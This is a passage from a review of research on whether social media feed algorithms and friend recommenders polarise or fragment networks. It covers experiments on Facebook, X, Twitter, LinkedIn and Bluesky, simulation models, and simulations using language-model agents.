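Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied how much users saw from politically like-minded sources during the 2020 US election and whether this polarised them. Meta worked with them under an agreement that it could not block publication. They first measured what American adults saw on Facebook. The median user received 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from sources with the opposite leaning. About one user in five received more than 75% from like-minded sources. Political posts and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

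They then recruited 23,377 users and randomly assigned about half of them to a feed that ranked all posts from like-minded sources lower, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Users kept their friends and follows, so the experiment changed exposure much as the simulated filters do, but in the opposite direction.

| Source of posts | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
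| Opposite leaning | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

People with the changed feed saw somewhat less uncivil content and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation. They also clicked, liked or shared a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw and a smaller proportion of the posts from the other side, which partly offset the change in ranking.

Participants' attitudes did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues had chosen eight outcomes in advance, including dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight, and seven of the estimates were within 0.03 of zero.

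A rough calculation shows how far this is from the simulations. If a like-minded post counts as +1, an opposing one as −1 and any other as 0, the average score fell from 0.33 to 0.08. If people adopted the average leaning of their feed and had no other influences, they would have moved a quarter of the way from their own camp's typical view to the centre. With two equal camps, that is about 0.25 standard deviations, at least twice as large as any effect consistent with the experiment's results. People evidently have other influences, change their minds more slowly than the models assume, or both.

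The experiment does not rule out harm from like-minded feeds. It reduced like-minded exposure, partly for ethical reasons, and increasing it might have a larger effect. It lasted three months, while most participants had used Facebook for years. Participants' friends mostly kept the ordinary ranking, so the experiment could not measure what happens when everyone's feed changes at once and people start writing different posts.

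### What X's feed did to follows

An experiment on X suggests why removing an algorithm may have less effect than introducing one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Some users had already chosen each kind of feed, so the experiment measured the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

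Switching on X's feed algorithm raised engagement and moved users' opinions on current issues to the right, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

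Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference to changes in whom users followed. The algorithm promoted conservative content, ranked posts from traditional media lower, and included posts from accounts that users did not follow. They found that this led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after the algorithm was off. The analysis of follows in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* covers 2,387 users who agreed to share their lists, and it shows this persistence only over a period of weeks.

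The simulations in this section fix the ties, so they leave out this effect. A feed that changes whom people follow alters the network that every later feed draws on, including a chronological one. The result may also help explain why the Facebook experiment found so little. If years of ranking had already shaped people's friends, pages and groups, changing the order of posts would leave most of that influence in place. But the two experiments also differed in platform, year and kind of change, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

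X's algorithm did not clearly polarise its users. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) notes in its summary of the experiment that neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility towards the other party. A general shift to the right among users is also different from two camps moving apart, and could even bring the camps closer together if the users who moved had been on the left.

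Ranking can change users' feelings briefly without having a lasting effect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter's ranking, found that users felt warmer towards their own political side and colder towards the other after reading posts selected by the engagement-based ranking than after reading posts from a chronological feed. It also cites a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which found no significant effect of the ranking on hostility between parties over up to three months.

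### Do these effects depend on a user's starting network?

The Facebook experiment comes closest to testing this. Nyhan and colleagues checked whether the effect on attitudes differed between users who had previously seen many like-minded posts and those who had seen few. They also compared users by ideology, political knowledge, digital skills and prior exposure to political content. None of the 272 subgroup estimates was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

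This counts against the idea that people in uniform networks gain most from a more mixed feed. However, previous exposure is only a proxy for network structure, because it depends on how often a user's friends post and how Facebook ranked those posts, as well as on who the friends are. A user with mostly like-minded friends could have the same one-sided feed as a user with mixed friends whose posts the ranking had hidden. Previous exposure also doesn't measure clustering.

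The X experiment mainly compared users who had previously chosen different feeds, which also isn't a comparison of networks. Users of the algorithmic feed had probably come to follow different accounts by the time the experiment began, but other differences may have led them to choose that feed in the first place.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* keeps existing ties fixed and simulates a chronological feed in which users see only prominent accounts they had already reposted. Without algorithmic ranking, users engaged less on average but spread their attention more evenly over those accounts, instead of concentrating on the ones similar users favoured. This suggests that ranking can narrow people's attention even when the network stays the same, but the simulation does not measure the effect on their opinions.

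*Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* provides the clearest evidence that the starting network matters. The study used automated Twitter accounts that behaved neutrally but began by following different political sources. The first accounts a bot followed strongly affected what it saw later, but the effect was not symmetrical. Bots that started with right-leaning sources continued to see and share conservative content, while those that started with left-leaning sources drifted towards the centre and began to see and even spread more conservative posts.

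## What did people recommenders do to real networks?

On 30 July 2010 Twitter launched "Who to follow", a panel beside the timeline that usually suggested three accounts at a time, often friends of friends. Every user had it within about a week. Data from the weeks just before the launch provide a baseline without a recommender, which later snapshots of Twitter lack.

### The launch of "Who to follow"

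Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, compared new follows in the weeks before the launch with those in the weeks after the rollout.

| New follows on Twitter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number per day | 7.7 million | 9.5 million |
| Share that closed at least one triangle | 72% | 75% |
| Median number of triangles closed | 5 | 7 |
| Share going to accounts with more than 10,000 followers | 25% | 29% |
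| Share that the other person returned | 38% | 36% |

Before Twitter introduced its recommender, nearly three quarters of new follows closed a triangle. The recommender added 1.8 million follows a day, and roughly nine in ten of those closed a triangle. Its panel also named the mutual contacts, which may have encouraged follows, since Mosleh and colleagues found that a visible mutual contact makes people more likely to follow back.

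Popular accounts gained the most from recommendations. A friend-of-friend recommender suggests accounts roughly in proportion to how many followers they have, but without it, larger accounts grow at a lower percentage rate. Before the launch, accounts with a few hundred followers gained about 0.3% a day and those with more than a million gained about 0.1%. If suggestions add 0.05 percentage points a day for everyone, growth speeds up by a sixth for the smaller accounts and by half for the largest. The measured increases were close to this, about 15% for accounts with up to 10,000 followers and 50% for those with more than 100,000. Users were also over three times as likely as average to accept a suggestion when it was one of the most popular accounts.

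Shared popular accounts hold a follower network together. By rough arithmetic, nearly half of the extra follows went to accounts with more than 10,000 followers, so the launch probably made Twitter harder to break apart. However, Su, Sharma and Goel did not count the network's connected parts.

The effect on segregation is harder to guess. In the block model with an h of 0.65, a new tie between people with five shared contacts stays within a group 71% of the time, and one between people with seven stays within a group 78% of the time. If real networks worked the same way, the rise in the median number of shared contacts from five to seven would mean more segregation. But popular accounts close many triangles because many of a user's contacts already follow them, and the block model leaves out popularity. Su, Sharma and Goel had no data on groups or opinions and left the question to later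 work.

The data also didn't show whom people stopped following, because Twitter's records kept only the latest event for each pair of accounts and the analysis used ties that still existed a year later. In the simulations, dropped ties largely determine whether a network splits.

### Facebook in New Orleans

Facebook's "People you may know" had a similar effect. In *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, Malik and Pfeffer (2016) used dated friendships that other researchers had collected from the profiles of about half the users in Facebook's New Orleans network. They fitted one trend to the days before 26 March 2008, when Facebook appears to have introduced the feature, and another to the days after, then measured the gap between the two trends at that date.

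Users had been adding about 314 friendships a day, and that rate jumped by 201 to 356 a day, depending on the statistical method. Each new friendship closed about six triangles on average before the jump and nearly ten afterwards. The network's clustering coefficient also began to rise faster.

Gizmodo dates Facebook's announcement of the feature to May 2008, so users seem to have had it some weeks before then. The date used in the analysis is based on both earlier research and the jump in the data, and something else could have changed at the same time. Still, the sudden rise in triangles per friendship is what a friend-of-friend recommender should produce.

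According to an earlier analysis that Malik and Pfeffer describe, about 60% of the increase came from pairs who could have connected more than six months before, and 20% from pairs who could have connected more than a year before. Many were presumably old acquaintances who had not yet added each other. In that case the recommender was copying existing social circles onto Facebook more than it was creating new ones, and it would have copied any segregation in those circles too. Nobody measured that segregation, since the data contain no information about politics and Malik and Pfeffer examined only ties, triangles, clustering and density.

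Both launches show that the platform itself created some of the clustering in later data. A researcher who downloaded the New Orleans network in 2009 and used its triangles to measure human habits would have partly measured the effects of Facebook's software.

Comparisons over a few weeks may also mislead about long-run effects. In simulations from *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), friend-of-friend suggestions made the number of ties per person more equal at first, but much less equal later. Some effects continued after the suggestions stopped, because people kept building on the ties the recommender had created.

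### Experiments at Twitter and LinkedIn

In *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks*, Su, Kamath and colleagues (2019) varied the accounts suggested to people who joined Twitter in 2016. Twitter's software produced a pool of several dozen candidates for each new user. The researchers linked candidates who had many followers in common and looked for separate clusters in the resulting network. They then promoted 20 accounts to the top of the list. One group of users saw 20 from the largest cluster, another saw ten from each of the two largest, and a third saw six or seven from each of the three largest. A control group saw the usual list.

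The suggestions changed people's networks only when people accepted all of them. About 2% of users followed exactly the 20 suggested accounts, partly because the page offered a "follow all" button. Among them, the average similarity between followed accounts, measured by how many followers they shared, was 0.084 in the single-cluster group and 0.051 in the three-cluster group, and this gap lasted. But among users who went on to follow 30 accounts, the groups hardly differed, because people had mixed the promoted suggestions with others they chose themselves.

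The experiment mainly tested whether a more varied set of contacts keeps people on Twitter, and it found no significant difference three months later. Its eligibility figures are more relevant to fragmentation. Of the 4.2 million new users sampled, only about 500,000 had a candidate pool with three large enough clusters. Users with few known contacts on Twitter generally had most of their candidates in one big cluster, so the recommender could not offer them a varied list. Existing ties therefore limit what a recommender that relies on them can suggest. But Su, Kamath and colleagues excluded these users, so the experiment cannot show how having most candidates in one cluster changes the recommender's effect.

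LinkedIn ran much larger experiments in 2015 and 2019, randomly assigning more than 20 million members to versions of "People You May Know" that produced more or fewer weak ties. A tie counted as weak if the two people had few mutual contacts relative to their combined number of contacts, a ratio that is almost exactly the Jaccard index. The 2019 experiments alone covered about two billion new connections.

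In LinkedIn's experiments, moderately weak ties helped people most in changing jobs. The chance that a connection led to a job rose with the number of mutual contacts up to about ten, then fell. The experiments also show that a platform can choose how local its members' new ties are, because the number of mutual contacts was among the most important inputs to the recommender's ranking and engineers could change its influence. In the simulations by Dantas Franco's group, a similar setting determined whether the network stayed whole or broke into many parts.

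The researchers measured clustering around each member, and the average across US states was roughly 0.07 to 0.10. However, they compared effects on jobs and job applications between industries, not between members with more and less clustered networks. They did not study politics or opinion.

Experiments that assign individuals to different recommenders also have a weakness that a larger sample can't fix. Comparing two LinkedIn members is fair only if one member's suggestions don't affect the other's, so the researchers checked that such spillovers were negligible. But the simulations predict harm through those spillovers, as when Dan's new tie to Ben changes whom Facebook suggests to Ada. An experiment that rules them out will miss a network that is slowly dividing. To detect that, researchers would have to assign whole communities to different recommenders.

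Su, Sharma and Goel describe an experiment at IBM in which Daly and colleagues divided users of an internal social network, SocialBlue, into groups of about 600 and showed each group suggestions from only one of four recommenders. Daly's team compared clustering, activity and how contacts were spread across people, and found that the friend-of-friend recommender favoured popular users. The study did not measure political division, and colleagues at one company are a poor guide to it.

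### An audit of Twitter's recommender

The best evidence on political parties comes from Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*. In September 2022 they created 20 Twitter accounts, each of which began by following one candidate for the US Senate. Twice a day, half of the accounts followed everyone that "Who to follow" suggested on the home page. The other half instead followed people retweeted by accounts they already followed. Each account stopped when it followed as many people as a typical real follower of its candidate did.

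The researchers then removed the test account and examined the ties among the accounts it followed, including their density (the share of possible ties that exist). They also labelled an account left- or right-leaning if at least 80% of its election-related retweets came from one side's influential accounts, and neutral otherwise.

| First follow | How the account grew | Density | Connected parts | Same-side accounts followed |
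|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Twitter's suggestions | 0.18 | 14 | 41% |
| Democrat | Contacts' retweets | 0.07 | 26 | 51% |
| Democrat | Real followers, for comparison | Not measured | Not measured | 47% |
| Republican | Twitter's suggestions | 0.19 | 18 | 20% |
| Republican | Contacts' retweets | 0.13 | 31 | 79% |
| Republican | Real followers, for comparison | Not measured | Not measured | 43% |

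Twitter's recommender made networks less partisan. It also made them denser and less fragmented, at least around a single user. In many simulations, density, fragmentation and partisanship go together. In the model by Veider and colleagues, for example, friend-of-friend links create both triangles and fragments.

Popularity is a likely reason. The accounts that the recommender suggested had a median of several hundred thousand followers, roughly ten times the median for accounts found through retweets. A widely followed singer or newspaper is likely to share contacts with everybody and to count as neutral.

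That also limits the political result. Duskin and colleagues report that an index of ties across party lines was higher for accounts that used the recommender. Five of the six published values equal one minus twice the same-side share, so the index counts neutral accounts as opponents. An account that followed mostly sports stars would score as highly mixed. The recommender clearly lowered the share of same-side ties, but the index does not show how often it introduced people to the other side.

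The test accounts also accepted every recommendation, whereas real users prefer their own side. The real followers' networks were more partisan than those the recommender built and less partisan than those built from retweets, which fits the idea that much of the partisanship comes from users' own choices. Only 19 accounts remained at the end, so the results also depend partly on chance. Two accounts that started with a Republican ended up following more left-leaning than right-leaning people, perhaps because of a few early random choices. The audit covers Twitter in late 2022, and it can't be repeated in the same way because access to the data was later restricted.

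### Four recommenders on part of X's network

Researchers can rarely change a platform's recommender, so *Analysis of Echo Chamber Formation by Friend Recommendation* (Iwanaga and Tajima, 2025) simulated recommendations on part of X's real follower network. The simulation used 48,000 accounts, the 709,000 follows among them, and up to 50 posts from each account. A standard algorithm divided the accounts into 12 communities.

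The simulation compared four recommenders: one that suggests the account with the most similar topics, one that counts shared contacts, Adamic–Adar, and a personalised version of SALSA. In each round, it measured the network and then added the suggested ties. Users accepted every suggestion and never changed their opinions.

Their measures make two distinctions that other studies often don't make clearly. The first is between link bias, which concerns who has ties to whom, and content bias, which concerns what people post about. The second is between global bias, a property of the whole network, and local bias, a property of one user's suggestions.

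| Type of bias | What Iwanaga and Tajima measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global link | Modularity of the whole network | Rose under all four, and at an increasing rate under shared contacts and Adamic–Adar |
| Global content | How distinctly users fall into groups by the topics of the accounts they follow | Rose under all four at no increasing rate |
| Local link | Share of the communities that supply a user's suggestions | SALSA drew on the most communities |
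| Local content | Similarity of topics among the accounts suggested to one user | Highest when the recommender matched topics |

The acceleration in modularity is the most relevant result. A new tie inside a community gives its members another shared contact, which makes the recommender more likely to suggest further ties there. Existing structure could strengthen a recommender's effect in this way, and here it did so in a network that real people had formed. SALSA also uses ties, but its modularity rose without accelerating. Kyoto University's *Presentation of the research by Masafumi Iwanaga at ACM Hypertext 2025* (2025) reports that SALSA's suggestions came from a wider range of communities than even the topic-matching recommender's. Popularity is again the likely explanation, since SALSA's walks tend to end at accounts that people in several communities follow. So the choice among rules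 that all use shared contacts can matter more than the choice between using ties and using content.

The simulation only added ties, so the network could not fragment. It had no recommender that suggested random strangers, which makes it hard to know how much of the rise in modularity any local rule would cause. It also measured topics, not opinions, so Ada and Hugo could look alike in a comparison of their words, since both would write about the bypass. The simulation began from one network, which Twitter's own recommender had been shaping for more than a decade.

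### Starter packs on Bluesky

For comparison, users of Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, can suggest accounts to each other. Since June 2024 any user has been able to publish a "starter pack" of up to 150 accounts, which others can follow with one click. *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues, 2025) identified these mass follows in Bluesky's public records. By the end of 2024, packs had created about 309 million of the network's 1.55 billion follows, or 20%, and 94% of the follows that packs had produced were still in place.

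The researchers then deleted those ties and counted the remaining strongly connected parts, in which every account can reach every other by following ties in the direction they point. The number of parts rose only from 8.25 million to 8.27 million, and the largest shrank from 16.61 million accounts to 16.58 million. Balduf and colleagues infer that packs tighten existing communities instead of connecting separate ones, and might worsen echo chambers.

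The numbers show only that nearly everyone who used a pack had other ties to the main body of the network. They do not show whether pack ties ran within or between communities, because deleting a follow between two communities also leaves the count unchanged if other follows already join them. Deleting the ties also does not show what Bluesky would have looked like without packs, since users would have found other people to follow.

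Adleyba and Varol (2026), in *Who Belongs Together*, provide better evidence that packs are cohesive. They studied 2,718 packs that each attracted at least five new users. Members of the same pack posted about more similar things than other accounts on the same broad topic, followed one another back more often and shared many followers. But they collected the follow data in April 2026, long after most users could have adopted a pack, so members may have been a community before someone listed them or may have become one because of the list.

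*Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (2026) concerns an earlier step, when a user interacts with an account they don't follow and sometimes goes on to follow it. It does not isolate the effect of a recommender either.

### Did the starting network matter?

None of these studies compares users or communities that began with different levels of homophily or clustering, so none tests the central part of Veider and colleagues' claim, that existing structure makes a recommender more divisive.

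| Evidence | Clustering | Segregation | Opinion change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter launch, 2010 | Triangles closed by new ties | No | No |
| Facebook launch, 2008 | Triangles and clustering coefficient | No | No |
| Twitter experiment, 2016 | Followers shared by followed accounts | No | No |
| LinkedIn experiments, 2015 and 2019 | Mutual contacts of new ties | No | No |
| Duskin and colleagues | Density around each test account | Party mix of followed accounts | No |
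| Iwanaga and Tajima | Not directly | Between communities, by modularity | No |
| Balduf and colleagues | No | No | No |

There is strong evidence that friend-of-friend recommenders add triangles. The evidence on segregation is thin, and the only study of it in a live recommender found less partisanship. There is no evidence on opinion. Simulations by Cinus's group suggest that the effects would be largest where communities agree internally but have many ties between them, but no one has looked for such communities in the launch data.

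The closest support for the claim concerns a minority's visibility rather than polarisation. According to a summary of *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), recommenders do not create bias but "simply amplify bias in networks where it exists". In the paper's mathematical model, a minority receives a smaller share of ties than its share of the population, and a recommender makes that share smaller still. The result compares a network with and without a recommender, so it provides little evidence about how the damage grows with homophily.

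*Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations* (2017) called the effect of recommendations on the diversity of people's contacts a key open question. In *Homophily, Social Capital, and Social Trust*, Enikolopov and Petrova (2025) think that friend recommenders play an important role in how homophilic online networks become, but still receive too little attention compared with feed algorithms.

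Some of the missing comparisons could be made with existing data. The New Orleans friendship data include dates, so researchers could sort users by how clustered their contacts were in early 2008 and check whether "People you may know" added more triangles for one group than for another. Bluesky would allow a fuller test because its public records include posts and unfollows. Researchers could use the posts to estimate a user's political leaning before the user adopted a starter pack, and the unfollows to see which ties people dropped as well as which they added.

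## Do remedies work in networks that are already divided?

A platform might prevent a recommender from dividing a network by changing what the recommender suggests. Repairing a network that is already divided is a different task, and many studies of remedies test only prevention because their simulated networks start out mixed.

### Is separation inevitable?

The most pessimistic result comes from *Positive algorithmic bias cannot stop fragmentation in homophilic networks* (Blex and Yasseri, 2020). In its model, everyone belongs to one of two groups and starts with one tie, which is equally likely to be with a member of either group. At each step, everyone forms a new tie and may lose existing ones, though the longest-standing ties are the least likely to be lost. The more of a person's contacts belong to the other group, the more likely their next tie is to be within their own group. "Homophilic"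 in the title refers to this preference, since the initial ties are formed without it.

Blex and Yasseri argue that ties between the groups eventually vanish. They then add a platform that converts some ties within groups into ties between them. In their analysis, this slows the separation a little at first but delays it only briefly, and the amount of conversion needed to prevent it keeps growing.

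However, this conclusion doesn't follow from their model. A person is certain to form their next tie within their own group only if all their current contacts belong to the other group. If ties between the groups had almost vanished, people's preference for their own group would be at its weakest, and they would start forming ties with the other group again. The proof shows that each additional tie matters less as ties accumulate, so the mix of ties settles down, but it doesn't show that the groups end up completely separated.

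For example, suppose the chance that a new tie stays within the group is the square root of the share of a person's contacts in the other group, a rule that meets the model's conditions. If all ties last equally long, the network settles with 38% of ties crossing between groups. If crossing ties last half as long as the others, it settles at 30%. If all ties last equally long and a platform redirects a fifth of new within-group ties to the other group, the share of crossing ties rises from 38% to 46%. It would have risen to 51%, but people respond by choosing their own group more often, which partly offsets the remedy.

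A network separates completely only if people's preference for similar others stays strong when few opponents are left, as in the model by Asikainen's group. Even in that model, introducing some strangers prevented complete separation.

Blex and Yasseri also left out persuasion and assumed an infinitely large network. They suggest that platforms could try to save fading ties, for instance by moving old contacts back to the top of the feed. Simulations by Bhalla and colleagues lend this idea some support, since protecting 5% of ties kept a polarised network connected.

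### Starting from two opposed communities

In *How Social Rewiring Preferences Bridge Polarized Communities*, Borges, Vasconcelos and Pinheiro (2023) simulated a divided network of 1,000 people in two communities, joined by linking only 20 people. They ran one version with random initial opinions and another in which each community initially agreed internally and opposed the other community.

At each step, one person reconsiders either an opinion or a tie. People who prefer similar contacts are more likely to drop a tie when many of their contacts disagree with them, and people who prefer variety are more likely to do so when many agree. Both groups drop a contact at random and link to a friend of a neighbour, regardless of that person's opinion. Even the people who prefer similarity don't seek out others who agree with them, so this is a much milder form of homophily than in the model by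 Veider and colleagues.

Starting opinions mattered when it took several contacts to persuade someone. If the communities began opposed and ties rarely changed, they stayed opposed in every run. If opinions began at random, some runs reached agreement quickly because both communities happened to settle on the same view. Opposed communities could agree only after rewiring had dissolved much of the boundary between them, which happened abruptly above a critical rewiring rate. A preference for variety led them to agreement faster.

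The result reversed when people readily adopted opinions that few of their contacts held. Both opinions then persisted under a preference for variety, while a preference for similarity, combined with fast rewiring, made agreement more likely. Borges and colleagues therefore recommend mixing the two preferences. However, they count any failure to reach consensus as polarisation, and a platform may not want all its users to agree.

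They also write that linking to a friend of a neighbour keeps the network connected, which is true if the new contact is a friend of the person dropped. If Dan drops Eve and links to Finn, whom Eve knows, a path between the two camps survives, but it doesn't if he links to Ben instead. A platform could apply this rule by suggesting one of Eve's contacts to Dan when he loses touch with her.

### Which new ties reduce conflict most?

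A recommender has to suggest people whom users want to know. Wang and Kleinberg (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, ask whether those ties also reduce conflict. Like Bhalla's group and Chitra and Musco, they use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each person's inner opinion is fixed. They define conflict as polarisation (the sum of squared distances from the average opinion) plus disagreement (the sum of squared differences across ties).

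They prove that adding a tie never increases conflict. A tie between persons i and j reduces it by

(zᵢ − zⱼ)² / (1 + dᵢⱼ),

where z is an expressed opinion and d is a measure of how far apart the two people are in the network. Since d lies between 0 and 2, closeness can change the effect by a factor of three at most, while the difference in opinion can change it far more. The bypass dispute shows this, with inner opinions at +0.5 and −0.5.

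| Change to the network of eight people | Conflict | Unhappiness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| Add Dan–Ben (allies, one shared contact) | 1.52 | 0.48 |
| Add Dan–Finn (opponents, one shared contact) | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| Add Ada–Hugo (opponents, no shared contacts) | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Dan replaces Eve with Ben | 2.00 | 0 |
| Dan replaces Cleo with Finn | 1.46 | 0.54 |

Ada and Hugo would be the most useful pair to connect, but a friend-of-friend recommender would never suggest them. The theorem is less reassuring than it seems because it covers only added ties. When people replace one tie with another, conflict can rise, as the fifth row shows.

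The last column shows unhappiness, which is disagreement with contacts plus the gap between what people think and what they express. Wang and Kleinberg take this measure from earlier work. They prove that conflict and unhappiness always have the same total, which is 2 here, so any change that reduces one increases the other by the same amount. By this measure, people are happiest when the two camps have no contact. Wang and Kleinberg call this a paradox and leave it unresolved.

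They also tested 13 methods on the Reddit and Twitter networks that Chitra and Musco had used. Twelve were ordinary recommenders, from the Jaccard index to graph neural networks, and the thirteenth selected ties only to reduce conflict. The researchers hid 100 real ties, mixed them with false ones and had each method select from the mixture. They scored each method by how much it reduced conflict, as a share of the largest reduction possible.

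Scores varied widely, from up to 0.95 for one graph neural network on Reddit to mostly below 0.2 for the Jaccard index. Some of the more accurate recommenders also reduced conflict more, so relevance and conflict reduction can go together. But the design favours accurate recommenders, because a false tie has no effect. The conflict-reducing method was the least accurate but usually scored highest, because the few real ties it found reduced conflict a lot. The most relevant ties are therefore not the ones that reduce conflict most.

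### What varied recommendations cost

*When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025) measures a similar trade-off for recommended items. It uses data from Ciao and Epinions, where users rate items and have social ties to one another. The simulated users favour items that fit their existing tastes, and the recommender also considers the tastes of their social contacts. Ties never change, so the study does not measure fragmentation.

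They tested four remedies, and the table shows how each changed the results relative to the unmodified recommender. Polarisation here means how unevenly users' tastes are spread, measured by the variance of the distances between those tastes.

| Remedy | Variety, Ciao | Polarisation, Ciao | Accuracy, Ciao | Accuracy, Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More randomness for users with narrow tastes | +6.6% | −9.9% | −2.4% | −3.7% |
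| More weight on negative feedback | +5.7% | −5.4% | −2.1% | −2.7% |
| Reordering each list for variety | +15.5% | −1.4% | −0.6% | +3.3% |
| Less weight on contacts with extreme tastes | +5.5% | −10.0% | −7.9% | −4.9% |

Reordering recommendation lists for variety reduced accuracy the least, and even improved it on Epinions, but it barely affected polarisation. Reducing the influence of contacts with extreme tastes lowered both polarisation and accuracy the most. A platform that judged remedies by the variety of its recommendations could therefore pick one that does almost nothing to reduce polarisation.

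"Accuracy" is the share of recommended items that closely match a simulated user's current tastes, so more varied lists tend to score lower. Real users might enjoy some of the items this measure counts as mistakes.

### Six changes to a simulated platform

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform whose 500 users were controlled by a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Each user had a profile based on a respondent to a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post, repost something or follow someone. The researchers ran each version five times.

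In the unmodified version, about 92% of follows stayed within a party. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that a platform can become divided without a recommendation algorithm. Users discover accounts through reposts and repost what they agree with, so they end up following their own side. However, this version did have a simple recommendation algorithm, which filled half of each user's feed with widely reposted posts from accounts the user didn't follow. The version with a chronological feed is better evidence for their conclusion, because follows there were just as partisan.

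| Change | Follows across party lines | Concentration of followers | Advantage of partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | No increase | Much lower | Larger |
| Fewer widely reposted posts | No increase | Lower | Unchanged |
| More posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| More posts that show empathy and reasoning | From 8% to 13% | Slightly higher | Much smaller |
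| Hidden follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hidden biographies | Little change | Slightly higher | Little change |

Promoting posts that show empathy and reasoning worked best, but the improvement was small. One of the five unmodified runs reached 13%. Larooij and Törnberg made each change stronger than a real platform plausibly could, so they treat the effects as upper limits. They also did not account for whether users would enjoy the changed platform.

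The follower network grew during each run, so the study tested whether remedies can prevent division rather than reverse it. They could help even less on a platform whose users already follow mostly their own side, since those existing follows would still supply much of the feed.

### Can simulated users stand in for people?

The simulated platform (h of about 0.92) was far more divided than Twitter (h between 0.62 and 0.68), so some of the resistance to remedies may come from the language model rather than from social media.

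In *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2025) tested how language models choose ties. The models tended to choose people who shared their contacts or traits, even a favourite colour. When a network began with two communities, most new ties formed within each community. The models' choices also closely matched people's answers in a survey.

That agreement may not extend to real behaviour. In the test of shared contacts, the researchers gave the models a list of the contacts each pair had in common and little other information. Mosleh and colleagues found that real Twitter users respond only moderately to a visible mutual contact.

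Larooij and Törnberg, who built the simulated platform, had already criticised such simulations in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). They reviewed 35 of them and found that many relied only on someone's judgement that the behaviour was believable. They also point out that several mechanisms can produce the same overall pattern. Their own platform is open to this objection because they justify it mainly by its resemblance to well-known patterns, although they did find the same patterns with two other language models.

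Small details of a prompt can also change the outcome of a simulation with language models. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Rewriting the players' descriptions as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, without changing their meaning, cut cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2 but by about one point with DeepSeek-V3.2.

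Ye and colleagues also varied how divided a network was at the start. They gave 100 simulated users fixed opinions about AI regulation and fixed ties, then let them post, repost and reply. A slight increase in the share of like-minded ties raised the share of interactions between like-minded users from 46% to 54%, and a further increase added nothing. Doubling the number of posts in the feed raised that share only from 54% to 57%. In these simulations the starting network mattered more than the feed, although the researchers compared only a few settings of each.

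Comparing a simulated remedy with a real one is a stronger check. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) added news posts to the feeds of nearly 14,000 simulated users and compared the result with an experiment on people. Attention to news rose in both, by a similar amount for each extra unit of news. This supports using simulations to choose which feed changes to try first, but it doesn't validate simulated follows, which the researchers counted only as engagement with news.

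### Would people accept the suggestions?

Some remedies assume that people will accept connections to those they disagree with. *Guided rewiring of social networks reduces polarization and accelerates collective action* (2023) describes an algorithm that suggests only people outside a user's own cluster, and its simulated users accept only those who hold the opposite opinion. Real users in the follow-back experiment had the opposite preference. About 14% returned a follow from a stranger in their own party, and 5% returned one from a stranger in the other party.

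These rates can be used to estimate what share of a platform's suggestions must come from the other group to stop segregation from increasing. The estimates in the table assume that the two groups are equal in size, that users accept allies three times as readily as opponents, and that each new tie replaces an old one at random.

| Share of ties within groups (h) | Opponents among friends of friends | Opponents needed to hold h steady | Suggestions accepted per 100, friends of friends | Suggestions accepted per 100, h held steady |
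|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 46% | 62% | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| 0.80 | 32% | 43% | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.90 | 18% | 25% | 12.4 | 11.8 |

A platform would lose fewer accepted suggestions by halting segregation where it is already severe, about 5% at an h of 0.9 compared with 15% at 0.65. Reversing segregation is harder. To bring a network from 0.9 down to 0.65 and keep it there, a platform would eventually have to draw 62% of its suggestions from the other group, more than if it suggested strangers at random. The participants in the experiment were unusually partisan, so the true losses are probably smaller.

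A platform could also avoid pointing out party differences, since most profiles, unlike those in the experiment, don't state a party. Dantas Franco and colleagues tested a weak preference for shared contacts with a related aim, to keep suggestions useful.

### What does contact with opponents do?

New ties between divided groups help only if people respond well to them, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of opinion models and experiments, describes a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues in which conservatives became more extreme after a bot showed them posts from the other side. It also reports that hostility between groups fell after people interacted in mixed groups and rose after they interacted with like-minded people.

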